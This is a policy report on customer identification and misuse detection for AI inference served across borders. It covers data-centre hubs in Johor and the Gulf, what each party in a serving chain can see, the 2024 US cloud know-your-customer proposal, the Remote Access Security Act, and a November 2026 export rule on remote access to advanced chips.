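# Who must identify customers and detect misuse when AI models are served across borders

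## Who serves AI models across borders, and what each party can see

Inference means running an AI model to answer requests after it has been trained. It takes specialised chips and skilled engineers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that few organisations have either, so most people and businesses reach large language models through a cloud service that another firm runs. A user in one country can send a request to servers in a second, where a company from a third runs the model on chips still subject to the export law of a fourth.

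The host state, where the servers are located, has some power over such an arrangement. So do supplier states, whose laws cover the chips, models or firms that the service depends on. At present, the main supplier state is the United States. US export controls on AI chips long covered shipment but not remote use. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US agency that administers these controls, issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries.

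People still disagree about who along the chain should have to identify customers and who should have to detect misuse. The candidates include cloud companies, the firms that run the models, their upstream suppliers and governments, while some people would make no checks compulsory. Each proposal assumes that the party it picks has certain information and some means of acting on it, but the parties differ greatly in both.

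### Why the servers stand in Johor and Abu Dhabi

A third-country hub is a place with large data centres that serves customers abroad using chips or models from elsewhere. The biggest in South-East Asia is the Malaysian state of Johor. Singapore, just across the strait, has run short of data-centre capacity. According to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional economic-surveillance body AMRO, Johor's share of Malaysia's operating capacity rose from almost nothing in 2020 to around 80 percent in 2024, largely because it is close to Singapore. Government incentives for investors also helped.

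Johor's data centres had 1,110 megawatts of capacity in operation in the first half of 2026, measured by the electrical power their computers can draw. That was up from 94 in 2023, and another 602 were under construction. These figures come from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, as reported in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). Vacancy in rented halls was 0.7 percent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that one Johor campus, owned by the developer DayOne, has computing power equal to about 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The megawatt totals cover every kind of computing, so they are only an upper limit on the capacity that runs AI models.

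Governments did more to create the Gulf hubs, where sovereign wealth funds finance projects before any tenant has signed, according to Marmore MENA's *Is the GCC the Next Global AI Data Centre Hub?* (2026). The report puts the Gulf states' export-oriented capacity at roughly 1 gigawatt and expects it to reach 3 or more by 2030. The consultancy Knight Frank's count for the whole Middle East is similar, at 1.2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as reported in Middle East AI News' *Middle East data centre growth to outstrip global markets*.

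The United Arab Emirates wants an industry to replace oil. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the country agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips. The main project is a 5-gigawatt campus, which the Emirati and American presidents unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. Since Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, officials have been working on a plan to spread the later phases over several sites. The country's national security adviser controls G42, the firm leading the project, so the data centre's owners and the state that would supervise it are nearly the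 same people.

### From the chip to the person typing

A hypothetical company is registered in Singapore and has servers in Malaysia that contain US-designed chips. On these servers, it runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. It sells access to a reseller, which sells that access to its own users. The company does not know who those users are.

The chip exporter, at the top of the chain, knows the buyer, the delivery address and any use the buyer has declared, but its influence mostly ends with delivery. Nobody can recall an exported chip or control its end use, while a provider that rents out the same chip can meter each customer and end the service at any time (Egan and Heim, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, 2023). However, the invented company would need an American licence for any new order of advanced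 chips, because the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires one for Malaysia and Singapore, except for buyers with a US parent (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The data-centre owner supplies the building, electricity, cooling and cables. Where tenants bring their own machines, the owner knows who each tenant is and how much power it uses, but ordinarily has no reason to log in to the machines. It can cut off the whole tenant, but this would also cut off the tenant's lawful customers, who may number in the thousands.

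An infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider rents out computing hardware on which customers run their own software. It may also own the building that houses the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what these providers know about their customers, based on six providers' privacy policies and interviews in the industry. Providers hold names, billing addresses, card details, network addresses and times of access. They also know which hardware a customer has rented and for how many hours, and they track power consumption and the traffic between machines. By design, they do not normally inspect the customer's code or data.

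Heim and colleagues found that customers can falsify much of the information they submit about themselves, but that records of the hardware and hours they use are very hard to tamper with because the compute provider does the measuring. A provider therefore knows more reliably how much computing it has sold than who bought it. Providers can easily close an account, and often do, but they cannot currently block a particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data, which they do not do.

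The inference host is the firm that runs a model on its own or rented computers and sells access. Its servers receive the prompts and send back the answers. Zhou and colleagues assume that whoever runs or relays a model has a full view of prompts, outputs and how the service operates, unless special technical protection prevents it. The host can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw a model. It decides separately whether to store any text or have anyone read it.

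There may be a reseller between the host and the customer, or an aggregator, which is a firm that offers many hosts' models through one account. The host then sees the intermediary's name, payment and network address instead of the users' own. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who buys through an intermediary cannot verify which model is answering without some additional mechanism. The customer is often a business with its own product, and the end user is the person who types the request, though they may be the same person.

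| Party | Identity, payment, network address | Volume of use | Prompts and outputs | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Buyer and delivery address | Number of chips sold | No | Future sales, but no chip already delivered |
| Data-centre owner | Its tenant | Tenant's power draw | No | Power and cables for a whole tenant |
| Computing landlord | Its direct customer | Hardware, hours, power | Not normally | A customer's account, but no single model |
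| Inference host | Its direct customer, perhaps a reseller | Requests and length of text | Yes, in passing; storage varies | A request, an account, a model |
| Reseller or aggregator | Its own customers | Requests and length of text | Yes, in passing; storage varies | A customer's account, a route to a host |
| Customer with a product | Its own users, if it asks | Its users' requests | Yes, for its product | A user's access to the product |
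| End user | Often only the product's brand | Own use | Own requests and answers | Own use |

### Who is asking, and what for

Know-your-customer (KYC) is the seller's duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether the seller may serve it. Egan and Heim describe it as a standard that banks developed. In a thorough check, the seller also looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Abuse monitoring is the search for forbidden uses in prompts, outputs or patterns of use, whoever the customer is. Each host and developer does this differently.

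Identity checks and misuse monitoring can each catch a problem that the other misses. Suppose a company on a sanctions list signs up with the invented reseller and uses the model to translate invoices. Every prompt is harmless, so even a perfect monitor would find nothing to report, and only an identity check would reveal that nobody should be serving the company. Now suppose a person with a genuine passport, living in a country that no rule excludes, asks the model to help write ransomware. That person would pass the identity check, and only someone who looks at the requests could notice the misuse.

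Identifying customers and detecting misuse also require different records, and in a long chain different firms hold them. The firm that signed the contract with the user has the identity documents, while the firm that runs or relays the model has the text, if anyone does. A firm with one kind of record will be tempted to offer it in place of the other, and regulators may be tempted to accept it.

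Identity checks and misuse monitoring can support each other. Banning someone for misuse has little effect if they can return the next day under another name, and patterns of use can expose a false identity, for instance when a supposed small design studio uses as much computing as a large laboratory. But neither kind of check can replace the other, and a law that requires "checks" without saying which kind leaves unclear who could comply.

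### Four ways to serve a model

How much each firm can know depends heavily on how the model is distributed. A developer sees the most when it sells its model through its own interface. It then controls the model, the serving software and the gateway, which Zhou and colleagues describe as authenticating callers, enforcing content policies and billing by the amount of text. It knows who pays, what they ask and what its model can do, and it can change the model or close the account. But it can identify only the account holder. If that customer has built an app for the public, the developer receives the users' questions without their names.

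Developers may also sell closed models, whose parameters they keep private, through large clouds. Contracts then determine what the developer and the cloud provider can each see. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells other firms' models through a service called Bedrock. For Anthropic's earlier Claude models, prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers who wanted the newer Fable 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them.

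That arrangement did not last. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS itself keeps the text for Fable 5 and its successors for up to 30 days and may review it. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access but receives none of the text, so a developer can require monitoring that only the cloud provider carries out.

What AWS retains depends on the model. For Claude Opus 4.8, it retains nothing, whatever the customer's settings. For OpenAI's closed models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, and this rule doesn't cover OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account, and it can suspend access to one model or to the whole service. It holds account holders responsible for whatever their own users type. If the customer allows requests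 to travel between regions, the retained text stays in the region that processed it, which may be in another country.

When an independent host serves an open-weight model, the developer has no list of accounts, no logs and no way to cut off a user. Only the host's own policy applies, and policies vary. The aggregator OpenRouter sorts its hosts into three tiers. Some do not routinely store requests after answering them. Others may keep any request, solely to prevent abuse. The rest keep data for a stated period and may train on it if they are marked as doing so. Customers can exclude hosts whose retention policies they dislike, which protects privacy but also lets someone with something to hide pick a host without logs. OpenRouter records the amount of text and the timing of each request. By default it does not store prompts, except for suspected child sexual abuse material and for hosts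 in the abuse-prevention tier.

The search company DuckDuckGo is an intermediary between users and two open-weight chat models hosted by a firm called Tinfoil. DuckDuckGo removes identifying details from the requests, and Tinfoil processes them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Tinfoil therefore runs the models without seeing who the users are or what they write. A separate contractor still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material.

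Outsiders can see least when a customer rents bare chips and runs its own model on them. The chip provider has the customer's account details and usage measurements, and can probably use the measurements to tell large-scale inference from large-scale training. In research that Heim and colleagues reviewed, classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that the test conditions were more controlled than those in a commercial data centre, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when each false alarm could be reported to a regulator. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that a model is answering questions. Only the customer knows what the questions are and who is asking them. The customer is in effect an inference host, with no company above it that can read the traffic.

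The hypothetical Singapore company runs another firm's open-weight model, so the developer doesn't monitor how the model is used. The company could read every prompt the reseller forwards, but the reseller is its only customer. Even if ten thousand people use the reseller, the company sees a single account with heavy and unusually varied use. If the company rents its machines, their owner sees one paying customer and busy chips. If the reseller insisted on sealed processing like Tinfoil's, the company couldn't read the prompts either, and the reseller would be the only firm in the chain that knows anything about the users.

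## The case for making cloud providers identify their customers

In 2023, no American law required cloud providers to identify the customers renting their most advanced chips. A Chinese company that export controls barred from buying such a chip could rent one by the hour without formal oversight. Egan and Heim proposed closing this gap by requiring firms that rent out computing power to know their customers, as banks must. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It never took effect, but its text is detailed enough to show whom such a duty would and would not cover.

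### Why start with computing power

According to Egan and Heim, the computation used to train AI models had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, and few developers can afford data centres of their own. So most rent, and most of the firms they rent from are American. The US government can therefore ask a handful of companies under its own law who is building the strongest models, which is much easier than searching for developers all over the world.

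Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can multiply a customer's chip-hours by the chip's speed to calculate how many arithmetic operations the customer has bought. Customers can hardly falsify that figure, and an identity check would link it to a name.

Egan and Heim reject banning Chinese customers from American clouds, a blunter measure that a bill in Congress proposed in July 2023. They expect a ban would cost American firms business and push China to build its own capacity or find computing elsewhere. A Chinese customer on an American cloud can use only as much computing as the provider allows, and officials can tighten that limit when their view of the risk changes.

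They also see domestic uses for the scheme. Officials would learn who is training the largest models and could check whether those companies keep their voluntary safety commitments. A footnote adds that an AI system trying to rent computers to copy itself would have to show that it was a legitimate legal entity.

### Thorough checks on a few large customers

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation. They suggested starting at the amount used for models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. They expected most customers either to stay far below that line or to pass it from the start, so there would be few borderline cases. Providers would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50 and then 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who crossed it without a completed check. Officials would revise the threshold regularly,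 perhaps lowering it as better algorithms got more out of the same computation, or raising it as society became better at coping with capable models.

Above the threshold, a provider would collect from each customer proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would ask what the computing was for and monitor whether usage matched the answer. It would also report customers who fit a high-risk profile that the government had drawn up. Egan and Heim suggest that warning signs could include being on a sanctions list, unclear sources of funding, and large data flows to or from a country of concern.

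The scheme needs officials who understand the business, so the two authors want a new unit in the Commerce Department to run it. The unit could order a provider to suspend a customer, and it should be willing to impose serious penalties. They point out that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

The last part of the proposal is international alignment. Egan and Heim estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run at the time. American technology companies own most of them, but Egan and Heim fear that if only the United States imposed the duty, customers who value privacy would in time move to countries with looser rules. They would try diplomacy first and threaten to withhold chips if that failed.

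Egan and Heim concede several weaknesses. Some specialised models that raise fears about biological or chemical weapons need too little computing to reach any sensible threshold. A customer could split one project among several providers, and antitrust law may prevent the providers from sharing information. Providers will also struggle to verify customers' stated purposes. The paper covers the development of models and excludes inference, though it mentions oversight of deployment as a possible future tool.

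### From two presidential orders to one rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It was aimed at hacking rather than AI. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, carrying out an operation and moving to other servers before investigators could catch up. They often rented through foreign resellers that might not record their identities. The order changed nothing by itself but, as the law firm Steptoe noted at the time, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules.

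The Commerce Department took three years to act on the first order. In the meantime, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023. It directed Commerce to require cloud providers to report foreigners who trained powerful models and to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, combined the requirements of both orders. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, named competition from China as a particular concern, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*.

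The proposal covers any "United States person" that offers infrastructure as a service, including an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. It defines these services as ones that let customers run software the provider has not chosen in advance. This includes virtual servers, whole machines and free trials. The Department thought the definition also included proxy services and the networks that deliver web content.

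Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on a few very large customers, while Commerce proposed lighter checks on every foreign customer, however small. The two approaches are compatible. Egan and Heim had already suggested using the 2021 order for light checks on customers of any size and adding full due diligence above their threshold.

### What a provider would have to do

Each provider would write a customer identification programme, a document on how it collects, verifies and stores customers' details. Before opening an account for a foreigner, it would have to obtain:

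- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the network addresses from which the customer reached the account, with the date and time of each access.

A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who exercises substantial control over it or holds at least 25 percent of it. The provider would collect the same details about them.

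The provider would then check those details, through documents or by other means, until it could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The Department left out national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had included, because it judged that verifying them would be too burdensome. American customers would have to give enough information to show that they were American, after which the rule would not apply to them. Each provider would decide in its programme when to refuse an account to foreigners who could not prove their identity, and when to restrict the account or monitor it more closely. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used.

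For hubs such as Johor, the duties concerning foreign resellers matter most. The Bureau of Industry and Security put these duties on the American supplier, which could deal only with resellers that ran an identification programme of the same standard. The supplier would certify each reseller's programme every year and give the Commerce Department a copy within ten days of a request. If there was evidence that a reseller was not checking its customers, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, the supplier would have to act. If the reseller still did not fix the problem, the supplier would have 30 days to end the relationship. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur would therefore have to check its customers to keep its supplier, even if Malaysian law did not require it.

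Providers would also have to report foreigners who trained, or might train, a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Department planned to set the technical conditions for such models in later rules. A provider would have 15 days to file after the transaction, or after learning of it, and deliberately avoiding the facts would count as knowledge. The report would include the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the developer protected the finished model from theft. In one of the Department's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The company that trains the model must report, but the building's owner does not have to.

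The Secretary of Commerce would also gain the power to restrict or forbid accounts under two "special measures". One targets a foreign person with a pattern of using American infrastructure for attacks, or of supplying it to attackers. The other targets a jurisdiction where a significant number of people do so. The Secretary would first consult the security departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. In judging a jurisdiction, the Secretary would also consider whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how helpful it had been in past investigations. A measure could last up to 365 days before renewal, but providers would have 180 days to start applying it. That is a long delay when attackers change servers quickly, though a provider could voluntarily close an account sooner.

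Anyone who broke the rule would risk a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For wilful violations, the maximum would be a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

A provider could gain an exemption from the identification programme by persuading the Secretary that it had a good programme against abuse. The abuse programme would look for warning signs, such as suspicious documents or unusual account activity, and respond by monitoring or closing the account. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and shared analysis with other providers. The Department was thus prepared to accept some misuse detection in place of identity checks, although neither can fully replace the other. The exemption would not cover the reports on AI training.

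### The objections and the replies

The Department had asked for comments in 2021 and received 21 responses. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but some predicted that they would fail because serious attackers know how to evade them. The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded this objection in 2024 without answering it directly. A partial answer is that the rule's stated purposes include giving investigators records they can request. A false name with a payment account and a list of network addresses is more useful to them than no record.

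Others complained of the cost. The Department replied by letting each provider design a programme to fit its size and risks. It estimated the annualised cost to the whole industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, depending mainly on whether the rule covered 25 firms or 1,837. The estimate assumes 20 minutes of work for each new foreign account and at most 1,000 such accounts per firm each year. That limit looks low for the four large providers that the Department says dominate the market. The Department could not quantify the benefits.

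Some commenters raised concerns about European and Californian privacy law. The Department answered that the law either did not protect the information in question or allowed its collection under an exception. Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. The Department said it had tried to keep costs to American business low, and it required the Secretary to weigh competitive disadvantage, among other factors, before imposing a special measure.

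In its proposal, the Department accepted commenters' argument that the 2021 order was about American products and did not extend to what foreign subsidiaries sold abroad. This was a large concession for anyone concerned about third-country hubs, because a provider can run its Malaysian data centres through a Malaysian company.

The proposal itself drew sharper criticism in 2024. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure firms, found "a number of fatal flaws" and predicted harm to companies, users' privacy and ultimately American national security. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, shared the aim of keeping attackers off American clouds but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. Agencies normally answer such comments when they issue a final rule, and the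 department does not seem to have issued one.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the presidential instruction behind the reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The identity checks and special measures rest on Order 13984, which he issued in 2021 and did not revoke. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted.

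The same agency returned to remote access in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), this time through export licences for chips. That rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers. It amends the export regulations, which the 2024 proposal was not part of, so the customer identification programme remains a proposal.

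### Training brings a report, but running a model does not

Suppose a foreigner rents a few machines from an American cloud, downloads an open-weight model and uses it to look for weaknesses in hospital software. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would check the customer's name, address and payment details. It would not have to file an AI report, because those reports cover only training, not running a model. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, so further training of a downloaded model might require a report, depending on technical conditions that the Department had yet to set.

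The provider would have little other reason to notice. It would have to tell the Department which tools it used to detect malicious activity and how it reported what it found, but the proposal sets no minimum standard for detection. The proposal also defines malicious activity only as attacks on computers and data, so it would not cover a customer who used a rented model for advice on growing a pathogen.

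The argument for starting with computing power is weaker for misuse of existing models than for training new ones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of connected chips, which customers usually have to negotiate for with a sales team, so a provider is unlikely to miss a project of that size. Someone who misuses an existing model may need only a few machines, which many firms rent out. Egan and Heim's threshold would not cover such a person. It might instead cover a large, lawful inference host, because a running total of chip-hours includes both training and inference, and a busy service uses a great many chip-hours in a year.

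An identity check would still have some value in the hospital case, because investigators could ask the provider for payment details and network addresses after an attack. But this helps only if the person who runs the model is the provider's own customer. In the hypothetical chain, where a Singapore company runs an open-weight model on servers in Malaysia and sells access through a reseller, whether the check helps depends on who owns the servers.

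| Where the Singapore company gets its machines | Who must identify the company | Who must identify the reseller's users |
|---|---|---|
| It owns them | Nobody | Nobody |
| It rents from an American provider's Malaysian subsidiary | Nobody, unless the subsidiary is itself a reseller for its parent | Nobody |
| It rents directly from an American company | The American company | Nobody |
| It rents from a foreign reseller of an American cloud | That reseller, as a condition of its supply | Nobody |

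The proposal depends on who provides the service or where the machines are located, so the chips' American design makes no difference in any of these cases. If the company owns its machines in Malaysia, there is no American provider for the duty to apply to.

The users go unidentified in every row because the Singapore company sells a model's answers. Its customers cannot load their own software, so on the most natural reading it is not reselling infrastructure and has no duty to identify anyone. If it rented out the machines, it would count as a foreign reseller in the last two cases and have to run an identification programme.

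A lawyer could still argue that it counts as one, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's commentary described the covered services very broadly, as any in which a customer contracts for access to hardware that someone else manages. On that view, the company would have to identify its own customer, the reseller. The reseller's users would be one step further away, and the American provider has no contract with the reseller. The sanctioned company that translates its invoices through the reseller could keep doing so.

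## The case for tying chip exports to the customers a data centre serves

The 2024 proposal would have covered American cloud providers but not foreign hosts that owned their machines. Export law reaches further, because advanced chips remain under American jurisdiction abroad, whoever owns them. Officials who have to approve a chip's sale can also ask whom the chip will serve, though until November 2026 they mostly did not.

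### Renting out a chip was not exporting it

The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control the movement of goods, software and technology out of the United States and then between other countries. The regulations date from a time when exporting meant shipping something, and in January 2009 the bureau had to decide how they applied to companies that sold computing capacity over a network. It concluded that selling capacity was not subject to the regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. If a customer used the capacity to produce controlled technical data and sent the data abroad, the customer, not the provider, was the exporter.

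Two later opinions went the same way, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. In 2011 the bureau found that a provider needed no licence for foreign IT staff who had access to customers' controlled data. In 2014 it found that people who used a program on a provider's servers, without downloading it, had not received an export. Both opinions addressed specific questions and facts, and Latham & Watkins stress that the bureau never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

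The opinions became contentious after 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of AI chips to China. A Chinese company then needed a licence to buy a top Nvidia chip. From November 2023 its foreign subsidiaries needed one too, because the bureau began to consider where a buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this test still applied. Yet the same subsidiary could rent the same chip from a nearby data centre. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) attributes the growth of chip-rental businesses in South-East Asia and the Middle East to this gap. It warns that some remote access could still break the law, for instance by giving the customer controlled technology.

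The gap that remote access leaves in chip export controls may be very large. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS on a bill that would close the gap, draws on reports that Chinese customers could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. That would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already tied some chip licences to remote users before it dealt with rentals in general. In a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the bureau required the buyer to run strict know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant also had to list any remote users located in, or with a parent company in, one of eight places that include China, Iran and Russia.

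### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying to give the bureau explicit power over remote use. The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Senators from both parties, led by Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. The Senate had not voted by the end of July, and Freshfields thought Congress might pass the measure on its own or as part of the annual defence bill.

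The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under American jurisdiction in a different location. The definition covers both deliberate and negligent access, but only where the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would let the bureau require licences for remote access, but the bureau would have to decide which items, customers and purposes need one.

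The dispute over S. 3519 is about which cloud services it covers. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, where the provider supplies software tools as well as machines, because a Chinese developer could otherwise avoid the bill by training a model on one. The House text has no such limit, and IAPS reads it as covering software as a service, meaning finished programs used over the internet. Hosted AI models are usually provided this way, so the House bill could let the bureau control who uses American models as well as who uses American chips. IAPS does not see this as a reason to exclude software, but it wants Congress to set clear limits on the power.

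The two bills differ from each other, and from the rule the bureau issued in November, on most of the points that matter to a host:

| | House bill | Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
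| Access to what | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the US control list | Advanced chips and servers that contain them |
| Kind of service | Any network access | Rented infrastructure | Direct or indirect access to computing power above a threshold |
| Legal effect | Power to write controls | Power to write controls | A licence requirement, already in force |

### What the November rule controls

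The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates advanced chips and, through them, the renting of computing power. Under its central provision, the new § 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

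Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge when a person deliberately avoids finding out, as when an exporter suspects that a Johor data centre has Chinese tenants and chooses not to ask.

A company comes from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese retailer therefore counts as Chinese, but a Portuguese company run by a Chinese citizen living in Lisbon apparently does not. The rule covers both direct and indirect access to the data centre, so a host cannot escape it merely by serving a Chinese customer through a reseller. The bureau will decide licence applications case by case.

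The control continues to apply after delivery. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local banks and two years later rents many of them to a company from Shenzhen, the change of use needs its own licence under the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security holds the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer responsible for obtaining it. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the current holder had no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign products with only a little American content is not available, so a server assembled in Taiwan around American chips remains subject to the rule.

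Data centres already selling such access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if they wish to continue. The bureau's stated penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions". That threat matters more to a host that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shopper sees or the videos that come next, are exempt. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security.

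A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, even if no Chinese company will ever use the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore order chips for Johor without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. The exemption doesn't extend to § 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers from there.

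To comply, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them. The 2024 proposal listed the records a provider had to collect, including the time of each login. The summary of the November rule lists no such records, which leaves more to each firm's judgment and gives officials more to dispute afterwards.

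The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence, because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the older term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and no part of the rule depends on a model being smarter than a person.

### Twelve million TPP, in chips and in answers

The rule treats computing power as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The common version of the newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

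A cluster of that size is small for a hub. The DayOne campus in Johor has nearly 770 times as much computing power. Even a modest host could cross the threshold with part of its machines. The Singapore company Bitdeer had 4,328 AI chips deployed at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer's AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026). If all of them were H100s, Bitdeer would cross the threshold by renting 18 percent of them to Chinese companies.

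A cluster of 760 H100 chips is large for someone who only wants answers from a model. If each chip, serving many users at once, produced 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, the cluster would produce about 65 billion tokens a day, enough for 65 million answers of about 750 words each. Real output varies widely with the model and the flow of requests, but a rate ten times lower would still give more than six million answers a day. A company could run a sizeable public chatbot below the threshold, and a criminal group writing malicious code would need a tiny fraction of that computing power.

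TPP measures speed, so on its face the threshold ignores how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with 700 H100s for a year stays under it, while one with 800 for an afternoon goes over. Egan and Heim's running total suits a regulator worried about a finished training run. The November threshold is easier to check, because a host already knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer.

Splitting an order between sites does not necessarily keep an operator under the threshold, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning facilities that share resources, balance work and copy data among themselves as one system. Four hundred H100s in Johor and four hundred in Singapore would exceed the threshold if one operator ran them this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from the rest. But a customer that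 rents 400 chips from each of three unrelated hosts stays under the threshold at every one, and no host can see the other two contracts. Egan and Heim conceded this weakness in their own scheme.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describe it as applying to computing provided to "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley Rein write of "an entity". If a host has a hundred Chinese customers, each renting ten H100s, it needs a licence when their 1,000 chips are counted together, but no single customer comes near the threshold. The word "aggregate" in the threshold favours counting them together, as does the advice to separate machines by group of customers. Morrison Foerster list the threshold and the counting method among the points on which companies should consider commenting, and the bureau will accept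 comments until 19 January 2027.

### Does a host that sells answers provide computing power?

Renting out 800 H100s to a Chinese laboratory plainly falls under the rule. A harder case is a host that charges a Chinese customer by the token instead of renting out chips. The customer only sends and receives text, without logging in to a machine or choosing the software, though the host may need hundreds of chips to answer.

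There are good reasons to think the rule covers a host that runs a model on a customer's behalf. The rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a company, and the bureau's stated aim is to keep the chips from being used for "training or running" advanced models. The exception for recommender systems also suggests that the rule covers inference. A recommender in use is a trained model answering requests, so there would be little need to exempt it if the rule covered only training.

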